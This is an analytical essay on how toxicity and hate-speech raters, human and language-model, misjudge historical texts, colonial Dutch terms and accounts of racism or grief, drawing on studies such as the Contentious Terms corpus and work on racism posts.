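# When raters without historical knowledge label history and trauma as hateful

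## What a toxicity label records and how a rater can misread history

In toxicity labelling, raters read short passages and label each one as abusive or harmless. Raters are usually people, though language models now often do the job. Developers use the labels to train a toxicity classifier, a program that gives new text a score or a category, because there is far more text than people can read. Newspapers run these classifiers over reader comments. Companies that build language models run them over the text they have collected and discard what is flagged, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), a survey of research that relied on one popular classifier.

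Many raters are crowd workers, recruited through online labour platforms, who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. They need little such knowledge to judge insults between strangers online, but historical writing is harder to judge. An accurate account of slavery or genocide has to repeat words and beliefs that would be vile if the writer endorsed them, and a rater who does not know the history has to guess whether the writer does.

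### Toxicity and hate speech

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, the classifier that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, by its developers at Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Definitions of hate speech are narrower. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, race or another part of their identity. It adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which governs Facebook and Instagram, covers direct attacks on people based on "protected characteristics" such as race, religion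 and national origin, but not attacks on concepts or institutions.

Toxicity and hate speech overlap but are not the same. "You are an idiot" is toxic but attacks no group, while an essay can claim that some race is born stupid without using a rude word. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that there is little agreement on what either term means.

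Perspective defines toxicity for comments in a discussion, so the definition fits an encyclopaedia article awkwardly. It requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make a reader leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters joined these conditions with "or", so either was enough for the label. A survivor's account of a massacre is not rude, but plenty of people would rather stop reading it, so a conscientious rater following the instructions could mark it as toxic even though it does not meet the published definition.

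### From guideline to threshold

Here is an invented encyclopaedia paragraph of the kind that causes trouble.

> In the mid-nineteenth century, several anatomists filled human skulls with seed or lead shot to measure their capacity. Collectors had robbed graves to get some of the skulls. The anatomists sorted the results by race, put the "Caucasian" skulls first and the "Negro" skulls last, and concluded that Africans were born with inferior minds. On this view, Africans could not govern themselves, and defenders of slavery used the tables to support their case. Later anthropologists abandoned the ranking because skull capacity varies with body size and climate and does not measure intellect.

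The paragraph describes race science, the attempt to rank human groups by bodily measurement, and ends by saying that the ranking was worthless. It contains no attack on anyone. The label it would get from a labelling pipeline depends on a series of decisions. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) describes these decisions for a real case, the search for personal attacks among 63 million comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The label there was "personal attack" rather than "toxic", but the steps are the same.

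The researchers' guideline was a single question: does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment? They tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. Crowd workers then took a ten-question test, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 70%, roughly the worst 2%. At least ten workers labelled each comment, compared with the usual three to five, according to Rob (2017), a practitioner who discussed the study on a blog.

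Suppose ten such workers read the skull paragraph and six called it an attack. A majority vote would label it an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the proportion, here 0.6, as the label and got a better classifier. Training adjusts a classifier until its output resembles the labels. Theirs used only short strings of characters or words from the comment, with no information about the author or the preceding conversation. From the skull paragraph, it could learn to associate the letters of "Negro" with attacks.

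A trained classifier gives any new text a score between 0 and 1 that predicts how raters would label it, though the score is easily mistaken for a measure of harm. If the training labels were proportions, the score predicts what share of raters would call the text an attack. If they were majority votes, it gives the probability that most raters would. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425. A museum catalogue entry that scored 0.45 would therefore count as toxic, even though the classifier had in effect predicted that most raters would not call it an attack.

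A false positive is a harmless text labeled toxic or hateful, and a false negative is a harmful text that escapes the label. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold that made the two equally numerous. Of the comments their classifier flagged, 37% were false positives, and it missed 37% of the attacks. But these figures treat the crowd's majority label as the truth. If the crowd had labeled the skull paragraph an attack and the classifier had agreed, the result would have counted as correct. A wrongly flagged text therefore does not show on its own whether the classifier or the raters made the mistake, since a classifier can flag text that every rater would have passed, and it can also reproduce a rater's error. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of the Wikipedia community.

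### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who says that Paris is crowded uses the word "Paris", while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole claims, which a writer can assert or can quote, report and dispute. The skull paragraph mentions the belief that Africans have inferior minds, whereas someone who asserts that belief in a social media post today uses it, and so attacks a group.

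An anatomist's treatise of 1840 also uses it, though the right label is less obvious. The treatise is hate speech by the United Nations' definition, and a rater who marks it as hateful has read it correctly. Historians also need it as a record of a period when respectable people held the view. Any mistake comes later, when somebody treats the label as a reason to remove the book from a collection.

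A yes-or-no label puts the post and the treatise in the same category, and a careless rater puts the encyclopaedia paragraph there too. Wulczyn and colleagues let their raters mark an attack as "reported or quoted" from someone else, but did not use the answers. Meta allows people to repeat slurs or other people's hateful speech to condemn it or report on it if their intention is clear; otherwise, it may remove the post. That rule is sensible for posts but suits encyclopaedias badly, because their neutral tone is meant to hide the writer's attitude. Programs also have difficulty telling hateful speech from speech that reports or opposes it, and Hartmann and colleagues list speech that answers hatred among the texts that Perspective gets wrong.

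### How a careful rater gets the paragraph wrong

An honest, attentive rater who has never heard of race science may mark the whole paragraph as toxic because of one word in its second sentence, "Negro." Many people now hear that word as an insult.

If the rater reads on, the old categories cause a less obvious problem. The anatomists used "Negro" as an ordinary term, and the writer uses quotation marks to show that the word is theirs, but a rater who judges it by its present sense will take it for the writer's own choice. "Caucasian" is still used in everyday American English, so the rater may not notice that it belongs to the same discredited scheme. Meanings can also shift when people reclaim a slur, as LGBT+ people have done with "queer", an example given by Weidinger and colleagues.

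Only the verb "concluded" attributes the next claim, about inferior minds, to the anatomists. Two sentences later, only the words "on this view" attribute the claim about self-government to them. Anyone who skims past these words will think the writer is making both claims. A guideline may even encourage this misreading. Meta forbids unsupported comparisons of inherent intellectual capacity between protected groups, and a rater who checks the paragraph against that rule will find one. The same policy has an exception for reporting, but the rater can't apply it without recognizing that the paragraph is a report.

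A rater may mistake the description of robbed graves for approval of the violence. The sentence expresses no regret, and someone who expects decent people to condemn grave robbery may hear indifference. "Made good use of the tables" is even easier to misread. It means that the tables served the slaveholders' purposes, but it can sound like praise.

Raters are more likely to make all these slips when they do not recognise the event. A rater who knows that anatomists published such rankings will read the paragraph as a summary of familiar facts, but one who does not may well think the writer made up the idea of pouring lead shot into skulls to prove a race stupid. That rater may have chosen a label before reaching the last sentence, which rejects the ranking.

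The same gap in knowledge can also lead a rater to miss an attack. A post that recommends "the old cranial tables" contains no slur, and a rater who has never heard of the tables will probably let it pass. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) assembled posts that had to read as policy concern, cultural commentary or a factual claim, so that someone new to the subject would not flag them on first reading. The evidence is mixed on which error is more common. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a finding by the researcher Zeerak Waseem that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after training. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from the targeted groups with outsiders, and the outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ones to content about Asians. Changing the threshold for calling a post toxic reduces one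 error but increases the other.

### Why more raters do not help

The usual safeguard against individual mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains that the proof assumes competence (each voter is more likely to be right than wrong) and independence (one voter's error does not make another's more likely).

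Suppose each rater mislabels a text with probability *p*, and the raters' errors are independent. The majority of a three-rater panel is wrong when at least two raters err, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 0.3 this is 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%. The same calculation gives the following chances of a wrong majority for other panels.

| Raters | Each errs 30% of the time | Each errs 60% of the time |
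|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 73.3% |

Adding raters helps when raters are mostly right and makes matters worse when they are mostly wrong. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of how people match photographs of unfamiliar faces, found that pooling answers improved accuracy most on items that about 70% of individuals got right, and could help only where the majority was already right. An average error rate may hide this difference between items. A dataset with 30% errors overall might consist of everyday quarrels that nearly everyone labels correctly and a few historical passages that most people misread. The 60% column applies to those passages.

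*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives an example with no moral content. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They know that it is a large, historic city in that state. The minority who say no probably also know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they are outvoted. Giving more weight to confident answers does not correct the result, because both sides were about equally confident.

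Their remedy is to also ask people how they expect others to answer, and then to choose the answer that is more popular than expected. Those who know about Harrisburg can foresee that most people will get it wrong, while those who do not know expect others to agree with them. Across 490 questions on several subjects, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It might work for the skull paragraph if a few raters knew what race science was and could predict how the rest would react. It cannot help if nobody on the panel has heard of race science, which could easily happen with only three or five raters.

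The independence assumption also fails. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's model needs the truth, guilty or not guilty, to be the latest common cause of the votes. Jurors who have all heard the same evidence share a later common cause, the evidence. Raters who see the same five sentences, under the same guideline and with similar schooling, are in much the same position. If they all made the same errors, a panel of nine would be wrong as often as one rater, and every row in both columns of the table would match the first.

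Replacing human raters with language models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how far their errors coincided. The effective number of independent raters is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. By the same measure, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The task was logical inference, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and "correct" meant the majority answer of 100 people, so these numbers do not carry over to toxicity. The errors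 coincided because raters who have learned from similar material tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and this probably applies to toxicity too.

Researchers often report a measure of agreement, most often Krippendorff's alpha, as evidence that their labels are good. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement in the data to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If two labels on the same text differ 11% of the time, and two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ 20% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.11/0.20, or 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues also obtained 0.45, which they described as in line with other crowd studies of online abuse.

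Alpha measures whether raters agree, not whether their labels are correct. If every rater marked each passage containing the word "Negro" as hateful and every other passage as harmless, alpha would be 1, and the label on the skull paragraph would be wrong. A historian who correctly disagreed with a panel of crowd workers would lower alpha. To find out whether the crowd has misread a historical text, a researcher needs to compare its labels with those of people who know the history.

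## Colonial terms in Dutch newspapers: scholars and crowd workers compared

Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Contentiousness*, tried to compare humanities scholars with crowd workers by asking both whether certain words were "contentious" in passages from Dutch newspapers. The newspapers dated from 1890 to 1941, when the Netherlands still ruled Indonesia and Suriname. The researchers used "contentious" for any word that is inappropriate or otherwise sensitive today, so the label is much broader than hate speech. "Half-blood", for example, is offensive when it refers to a person of mixed descent but acceptable when it refers to an animal.

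Museums and archives want to find outdated language in their collections, but the National Library of the Netherlands alone holds more than 120 million digital pages, far too many to check by hand. The Contentious Terms in Context Corpus, created to help with this, contains 2,715 passages and 21,800 labels.

### The words and the passages

The researchers took their words from *Words Matter*, a guide that the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures published in 2018. It explains the history of sensitive terms, says where they are appropriate and suggests alternatives. The museum called the guide "unfinished" in its subtitle, and the essays in the Dutch edition, *Woorden doen ertoe* (2018), suggest why. The title of one is a question about whether "slave ship" is disrespectful, and the title of another means "language cannot be 'tidied up'".

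Brate and colleagues kept only single Dutch words, which left 91. The guide lists 76 as contentious in at least some contexts and 13 as recommended alternatives, while the other two can be either. The researchers searched the newspapers for articles containing these words. Because the software that converted the scanned pages to text had made many errors, they favoured passages with common word sequences, which were more likely to be legible.

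According to the *Instructions for creating the ConConCor dataset*, the researchers drew passages for contentious words, alternatives and later additions in the ratio 20:20:5. Nearly half of the passages were therefore meant to centre on words that the museum recommends, such as "achtergrond". Most raters found the highlighted word contentious in 493 passages (18%) and harmless in 2,068 (77%), and there was no majority in 127 (5%). (The paper prints 79.6% for the harmless passages, but 2,068 out of 2,688 is 76.9%, so two digits were probably swapped.) Because so many of the words were included as harmless examples, the 77% is not an estimate of how much colonial vocabulary people find harmless.

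### The question the raters answered

Six members of the Cultural AI Lab, the research group behind the *Contentious Contexts Corpus*, first tried the task on 40 passages, with either three or five sentences of context. The corpus documentation reports that five sentences worked best, a judgement based on the testers' comments. The researchers did not measure whether people gave better labels with five sentences than with three, and even five may be too few for some passages.

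After the pilot, the main answer also changed from "contentious" to "contentious according to current standards". Before this, a rater could reasonably have judged "neger" (negro) not contentious in an article from 1900, because newspapers then used it as an ordinary word. The new wording makes clear whose standards apply, but raters often still need to know what the word meant in 1900 to decide whether it refers to a person at all. The instructions also told raters to consider the surrounding text and to choose "contentious" if the word seemed even slightly so.

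Under these instructions, a rater can correctly label a word contentious in a passage that attacks nobody. One passage in the corpus describes how a protest against the oppression of "negerslaven" (negro slaves) in America set off the war over slavery. Six of the seven crowd workers who read it labelled the word contentious, and a museum would probably want to know that the word is there. But a developer who reused those labels to train a toxicity classifier would teach it to flag a passage sympathetic to the enslaved.

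### How far each group agreed

The expert raters were volunteers from the Humanities Cluster of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, who could win one of ten mugs. They labelled 150 passages in three batches of 50, with seven people on each of two batches and six on the third. The researchers then recruited 416 crowd workers through Prolific, who each labelled 50 passages.

Krippendorff's alpha for the three expert batches was 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65. The crowd's median was 0.39, and most of its batches fell between 0.35 and 0.45. These figures leave out the answers "I don't know" and "illegible"; with all four answers included, the median across the corpus was 0.31. More than 80% of the scholars gave the same answer on 54% of their passages, and the crowd reached that level on 42% of its own. (Nesterov (2022), in *Culturally Aware AI*, gives the experts' median alpha as 0.53,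 but the middle value of the three is 0.50.)

The scholars agreed with each other somewhat more than the crowd workers did, but three batches is a small sample and the two groups read different passages. One possible reason is that the scholars knew more about history. Another is that they were colleagues and may have discussed such words and settled on similar views. A specialist in medieval Dutch would have counted as an expert, and the researchers collected no information about the scholars, so it is unknown how many had studied colonialism or came from communities that the words describe.

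The scholars disagreed with each other too. Old place names such as "Bombay" caused so much trouble that the researchers dropped them before the crowd workers began labelling. In a passage about the "Indo-Europeaan", a term for people of mixed Indonesian and European descent, two scholars found the word contentious, three found it harmless and two did not know. In another passage, the software had apparently turned "Mevrouw" (madam) into "Marron", the word for a person who escaped slavery, and at least one scholar labelled it contentious.

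Brate and colleagues also tested two ways of removing poor raters from the crowd. When they dropped the 30 workers who had failed at least three of five check questions, median alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.41. When they instead dropped the 83 who agreed least with other workers, it rose to 0.50. They concluded that careful selection could bring a crowd to the level of experts. But removing the people who disagree most will raise agreement in any group, whether or not those people were right.

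Some of the dissenters were surely careless. In a list of prizes for vegetables, one crowd worker out of seven flagged "roots", which is on the list of sensitive terms because it can also refer to ancestry. Removing that worker would probably improve the labels, but the filter could not distinguish them from someone who was alone in recognising an old, harmless meaning.

### The five passages that both groups read

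The corpus contains 2,715 passages. The scholars labelled 150 and the crowd 2,570, with only five passages going to both groups. The researchers used these five as check questions because the scholars had answered them unanimously. Three contained words that the scholars found contentious: "kaffer" (a slur for Black Africans), "neger" and "dwerg" (dwarf). The other two contained the harmless words "gemengd" (mixed) and "achtergrond".

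All 416 crowd workers answered these questions. Between 93% and 95% agreed on three of them, but only 40% and 56% agreed on the other two. Brate and colleagues do not name the two difficult passages or report which way the crowd leaned.

In a later study, *LLMs as annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026) returned to 2,090 of the passages and calculated how often a majority of human raters had found each word contentious. The rates for the five words were as follows:

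| Word in the check question | Scholars' unanimous answer | Passages in which most raters found the word contentious |
|---|---|---|
| achtergrond | harmless | 0 of 128 |
| gemengd (mixed) | harmless | 2 of 95 |
| dwerg (dwarf) | contentious | 13 of 21 |
| kaffer (slur for Black Africans) | contentious | 17 of 19 |
| neger (negro) | contentious | 25 of 25 |

Elsewhere, people almost never objected to "achtergrond" or "gemengd" and always objected to "neger", so the two disputed questions were probably the ones with "dwerg" and "kaffer". An unusual passage could make this inference wrong. If it is right, many crowd workers did not flag words that every scholar had flagged. A rater who called the skull paragraph hateful would be making the opposite mistake.

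A majority vote would not have corrected the answers to the harder question. If the 40% were the workers who gave the scholars' answer, and each worker judged independently, a panel of seven would reach that answer only 29% of the time. At 56% the chance is 63%, and at 94% the panel would almost certainly reach it. The two difficult questions also weakened the first filter, since a worker who failed both but passed the three easy ones had made only two errors and stayed in the study.

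Five passages are far too few to estimate how often crowds and scholars differ. They are also unrepresentative, since the researchers left out every passage the scholars disagreed on. The comparison does show that a question can seem obvious to every scholar and still divide the public.

### How the passage changed the label

By majority vote, 52 of the 91 words were contentious in some passages and harmless in others. About half of the raters, 220 people, labelled at least one word both ways, so they were evidently considering the context as well as the highlighted word.

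The majority found six words contentious in every passage. According to Nesterov, five of the six contain "neger", and the other is "aapman" (ape-man). Eleven words were never contentious to the majority, among them "kaukasisch" (Caucasian) and "ontdekken" (to discover). This fits the skull paragraph, where a rater was more likely to stop at "Negro" than at "Caucasian". But "trans", also among the eleven, was barely tested, since it appears in only one of the 2,090 passages that Zhao and colleagues used.

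Brate and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with "barbaren" (barbarians), which most raters found contentious in seven passages and harmless in 15. In one passage, "fate" has brought a rich Chinese man among the barbarians, and he wants a wife from his own tribe. All seven raters found the word contentious, and the researchers explain that it describes people as uncivilised. In another, social democrats promise to take revenge with the spiritual sword of their propaganda and not with the weapons of barbarians. All eight raters found the word harmless there, and the researchers describe its use as more metaphorical.

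The raters clearly noticed a difference between the passages, but they may not have understood the first one. The newspaper explains in brackets that the barbarians are the "non-Chinese", who presumably include its own Dutch readers. The writer borrows the word from the Chinese man's point of view, probably to mock that view, which is closer to mentioning the word than to using it. The social democrats use it in their own voice to insult their enemies. Someone who went only by the distinction between use and mention would have expected the opposite labels. The raters may still have been right about the first passage, because mocking a Chinese man's view of foreigners is itself contentious.

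Raters did well when a neighbouring word made the meaning plain. One article reports some 30 million "half-blood" Lincoln sheep around Buenos Aires, and all seven crowd workers who read it judged the word acceptable. They had more trouble with the results of a cattle show, where the second prize went to an animal named "Zwartje". The name means roughly "Blackie", and in other passages it is a demeaning word for a Black person. Three of the seven flagged it, three did not know and only one judged it acceptable. The word "hokkelingen", a farming term for yearling cattle, shows that the names belong to animals, but a rater who did not know the term could easily have taken the list for one of people.

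Words whose meanings have changed caused a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues read 50 passages closely and found some in which "marron" meant "brown" and "homo" meant "human being". People flagged such uses more often than a language model did. The researchers suggest that people may be more sensitive to a word's painful associations, or may not know its older, harmless sense. If the second explanation is correct, human raters made the misreading that the skull paragraph was meant to illustrate. The study does not establish how common this misreading was.

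### Language models in place of the crowd

Zhao and colleagues tested whether two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, could take over the labelling. They gave the models the original instructions and also tried a shorter question. They first applied both of the earlier filters to the human labels, which left 329 crowd workers and 19 of the 20 sets of expert labels. Alpha was then 0.51 for the crowd and 0.58 for the scholars. With the original instructions in English and a request to explain each answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters reached 0.53 and Llama's 0.50.

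The models agreed with people about as well as crowd workers agreed with each other. Accuracy is a less useful measure here because labelling every passage harmless would have matched the human majority on about 76% of passages. Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4o matched the majority on 78% and Llama on 77%.

With the original instructions, both models flagged too many passages as contentious. One labeled "barbaren" contentious in all 22 passages and the other in 19, while a majority of the human raters did so in nine. The models also flagged "primitief" when it described the condition of a plantation, and "koppensneller" (headhunter) when it was the name of a knife. Their labels were based on the word, while the human raters had usually taken the passage into account.

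The wording of the question also affected Llama's labels. When Llama followed the original English instructions and gave only a label, it flagged a word that people had judged acceptable in 32% of all passages. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the instructions with a single question, whether the word was potentially offensive, derogatory or hurtful by current standards. The figure fell to 6%, but the share of passages in which Llama missed a contentious word rose from 3% to 9%. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Clearer guidelines may therefore help only some raters.

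Here too the human majority label counts as correct, so a model that rightly read "marron" as brown would be marked wrong if most raters had flagged it. Zhao and colleagues list "marron" and "homo" among the words that the models flag too rarely, and conclude that the models have trouble with changes in meaning. That may be true in passages about people who escaped slavery, but where "marron" means the colour, the low score reflects the raters' mistake.

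### What a classifier could learn from the labels

Brate and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the corpus to predict whether a rater would usually find a given word contentious. It used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The classifier used the word's embedding and the rater's identity, but none of the passages. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to contentious and harmless words, was 76% to 78%, against 54% to 55% for a baseline that used only how often each rater chose "contentious". Much of the raters' response was therefore predictable from the word alone, even though the passage often changed their verdict.

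The researchers then looked for other words that tended to appear in contentious passages. They found 461, with "neger", "slaaf" (slave), "blank" (white) and "Suriname" near the top. Harmless passages were more likely to contain "vergadering" (meeting), "politiek" (politics) and "voorzitter" (chairman). A classifier that relied on such associations would tend to label articles about slavery in Suriname as contentious, regardless of the writer's view of slavery. The researchers did not build such a classifier, but developers who train one on the full passages would need to check for this.

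Some of the same researchers have since studied the newspapers without asking anyone to rate the terms. In *Contextual Profiling of Charged Terms in Historical Newspapers*, Brate, van Erp and van den Bosch used a program to analyse articles from 14 years between 1951 and 1995. For groups such as migrants, slaves and "Indians", it recorded the adjectives used to describe them, what they did and what others did to them. From a sentence about female migrants, for instance, it took the pair "migrant" and "female".

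The researchers calculated a log-likelihood ratio for each pair, −2 log(*L*₁/*L*₂), which is high when the pairing is characteristic of the noun. *L*₁ is the probability of the observed counts if "female" is equally common with "migrant" and with every other noun, and *L*₂ is the probability if each has its own rate. In samples they checked by hand, 88% to 97% of the extracted pairs were correct, depending on the type of pair. A curator can use the results to see how newspapers portrayed a group in a particular year before making up their own mind about the word.

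Looking at separate years is sensible because colonial categories changed over time. In *Tracing Colonial Discourse in Dutch Historical Newspapers*, Zhu, Paccosi and van Erp (2025) followed Dutch colonial terms from 1860 to 1960, through imperial expansion, a policy of education and welfare under continued colonial rule, and finally independence. They describe how the terms' meanings and connotations shifted as colonial relationships changed. A rater who has learned one historical meaning of a word may still misread it in an article from 40 years earlier.

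### Vocabularies that explain a term

The museum guide has also led to tools that give readers the history they lack. Nesterov, Hollink and colleagues turned expert knowledge about English and Dutch heritage terms into a computer-searchable database that links each contentious term to explanations and suggested alternatives. *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European project DE-BIAS then extended the approach to five languages.

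The DE-BIAS vocabulary has 687 terms, 161 of them Dutch. Its editors consulted more than 170 published sources and held 12 sessions with over 60 members of affected communities and their allies. Jewish participants discussed German terms, LGBTQIA+ groups discussed Italian and English ones, and Dutch and French speakers worked on migration and colonial history. Many participants wanted museums to explain contentious words rather than just replace or hide them. They saw the old wording as evidence of past discrimination, and thought that explaining it also acknowledged the people who resisted. The introduction to Europeana's *DE BIAS Vocabulary NL* (2024), the Dutch list, also warns that replacing offensive language is not always feasible or advisable.

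A detection tool searches catalogue descriptions for these terms. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, splits Dutch and German compounds and compares the results with the vocabulary. It discards matches that are part of a proper name, such as the Italian surname Sordo, which also means "deaf". About a quarter of the terms have both a contentious and a neutral use, like the English word "race". For those, a language model classifies the use as contentious or neutral, based on the description and the vocabulary's explanation. The crowd workers in the newspaper study were not given such explanations.

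To test the tool, the researchers had 145 people, including heritage professionals and members of affected communities, vote on more than 3,000 of its detections. Without the name check and the language model, 70% of the flagged terms were truly contentious. The name check raised this only to 71%, but adding the language model raised it to 87%. The tool also slowed from about 15,000 characters per second to about 800.

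The tool performed worst in Dutch. Depending on the language model, between 42% and 76% of its Dutch flags were correct, compared with 96% or 97% of its French flags. The researchers attribute this to the large number of ambiguous Dutch terms and the models' limited training in Dutch. They built the test set by searching for words from the vocabulary, so they could not measure how many contentious terms the tool missed. The results apply to catalogue descriptions, and newspaper articles full of scanning errors would probably be harder.

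Europeana, a website that brings together digital collections from across Europe, has run the tool on 7.9 million records, which produced more than 77,000 annotations. A visitor who opens an annotated record sees the original description with the contentious term highlighted and an explanation of its history. A false positive does less damage here than in a system that deletes text, because the visitor can still read the record and disagree with the note. The researchers still worry that too many mistaken warnings would teach people to ignore the correct ones.

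Participants in the sessions also said that many catalogue entries came from people outside the communities concerned, who had left out same-sex relationships or described cultural practices inaccurately. A list of words cannot solve this problem. The tool cannot flag a relationship that an entry omits, and only someone who knows what the entry should have included would notice the omission.

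## Accounts of racism and grief judged by outsiders

Raters also misjudge writing about recent events. People post about an insult they received last week or a friend who has just died, and strangers help decide whether the post stays up. These strangers may know a lot about the history of racism but lack the local or personal knowledge that the writer takes for granted.

### Complaints to the neighbours

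The psychologist Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans*, studied real posts from a social media platform organised by neighbourhood, focusing on those whose writers described being the target of racism. Lee's doctoral dissertation on the same project, *Won't you be my neighbor?* (2023), drew on millions of posts and compared these accounts with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race.

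The comparison matters because any complaint is negative. Suppose one parent writes that a man down the road shouted at her son to get off the lawn, and another writes that the man shouted at her son to go back to his own country. Both posts report a stranger's hostility, and neither attacks a group. A reader or classifier that reacted only to negative language would flag them about equally often.

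Cinoo Lee and colleagues ran real posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest language models of the time. The algorithms flagged accounts of racism as toxic disproportionately often, and users of the platform where the posts appeared reported them for removal at disproportionate rates too. Users and algorithms made the same kind of error, but this does not establish that one caused the other. The algorithms may have learned the pattern from human labels, or they may have reacted to words such as "racist" and "Black", which are hard to avoid in an account of racism.

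The users who flagged these posts chose what to report and may have had any motive, whereas raters have to label whatever they are given. Some users may have mistaken the writer's anger for an attack on white people, a misreading much like those of the skull paragraph. Others may have understood the post but not wanted the subject raised among neighbours, and their flags would look the same.

Sometimes the moderation rule is the problem. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how a user named Wysinger posted about racism and Facebook removed the post because it targeted "white men", a group defined by race and gender. Facebook warned her that she would lose access for 72 hours if she tried to post it again. The rule protected every race alike, so a moderator who knew the history of American racism might still have removed the post.

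Removing such posts also affects people who did not write them. In a follow-up experiment, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that witnessing a removal gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and of their own place in it. Lee also reports in a dissertation that onlookers felt more alienated from both the platform and the community.

Removing an account of racism also deprives neighbours of a chance to learn what happens on their own street, and the posts that remain can influence them too. Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial*, found that people who watched these discussions disapproved of those who denied the discrimination, but also adopted some of the denial. If a platform removes the account and leaves up sceptical replies to similar ones, later readers will probably be worse judges of racial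 discrimination.

These findings concern people who were the targets of racism. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) point out in *I'm so sick and tired of this* that the effects of racism vary with the setting and the person's role in the encounter. A bystander who reports a remark made to a neighbour may have to quote more of it and can say less about personal hurt, so readers might treat the post differently.

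### A reframed guideline

Cinoo Lee and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they reframed the guideline for judging posts, participants across the political spectrum became less likely to silence accounts of racism.

A guideline of a few lines can't teach raters much history. If new wording changes their decisions, at least some of them must already have understood the posts well enough to judge them once they knew what to look for. This makes ignorance alone a less likely explanation, and fixed political hostility less likely too. Haste may still have played a part, since a guideline can prompt a hurried reader to look again and notice that the writer is reporting an insult.

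Before adopting such a guideline, a platform would need to check whether raters still flag real attacks. Wording that made them reluctant to flag anything would protect accounts of racism, but it would also leave up the kind of insults those accounts describe. The guideline should reduce flags on the post about the man who shouted at the child, but not on a post in which that man repeats his remark to the whole neighbourhood.

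### Aggression and loss in Chicago

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared outsiders directly with people who knew the community. The researchers wanted to build a program to detect signs of coming violence in posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The 1,851 tweets they studied, all with images, came from 173 users in the network around Gakirah Barnes, a self-described gang member who died in 2014 at 17. Barnes had written more than 27,000 tweets, many about grief and violence as well as love and happiness.

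A local violence prevention organisation found two African American domain experts, a man in his early twenties from the community and a woman in her late twenties who worked for the organisation. The outsiders were two social work graduate students, one African American and one white. They had far more preparation than a crowd worker usually gets. The researchers taught them about the area's gangs and their rivalries, had them observe 20 users' accounts for a week, and corrected their labels on 100 practice posts.

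All four raters marked each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use. The paper gives each person's rate and a combined rate for each pair. The arithmetic shows that the combined rate counts a tweet if either person chose the label, so the share on which both agreed can also be calculated.

| Label | Either student | Both students | Either expert | Both experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 6.7% | 1.0% | 23.6% | 10.1% |
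| Loss | 18.0% | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.5% |
| Substance use | 17.8% | 11.2% | 15.5% | 9.4% |

(For substance use the paper prints 12.6% as the students' combined rate. That cannot be right, because one of them alone used the label on 17.2% of tweets. The 17.8% here follows from their individual rates and how often they disagreed.)

The experts and students differed most over aggression. They gave conflicting labels to 19% of the tweets, or about 350, and in 95% of those conflicts an expert saw aggression where neither student did. The students left unmarked about three quarters of the tweets that at least one expert had marked as aggressive. If the experts were right, the students' errors were mainly false negatives, the reverse of what happened on the neighbourhood platform.

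Trained outsiders mostly recognised grief in these posts. The students' labels for loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts', compared with 0.38 for aggression (1 would mean identical labels). The students also agreed with each other about loss more than the experts did, at 0.82 against 0.66. Mourning may be easier to recognise than a threat, since people who mourn a friend often say so openly.

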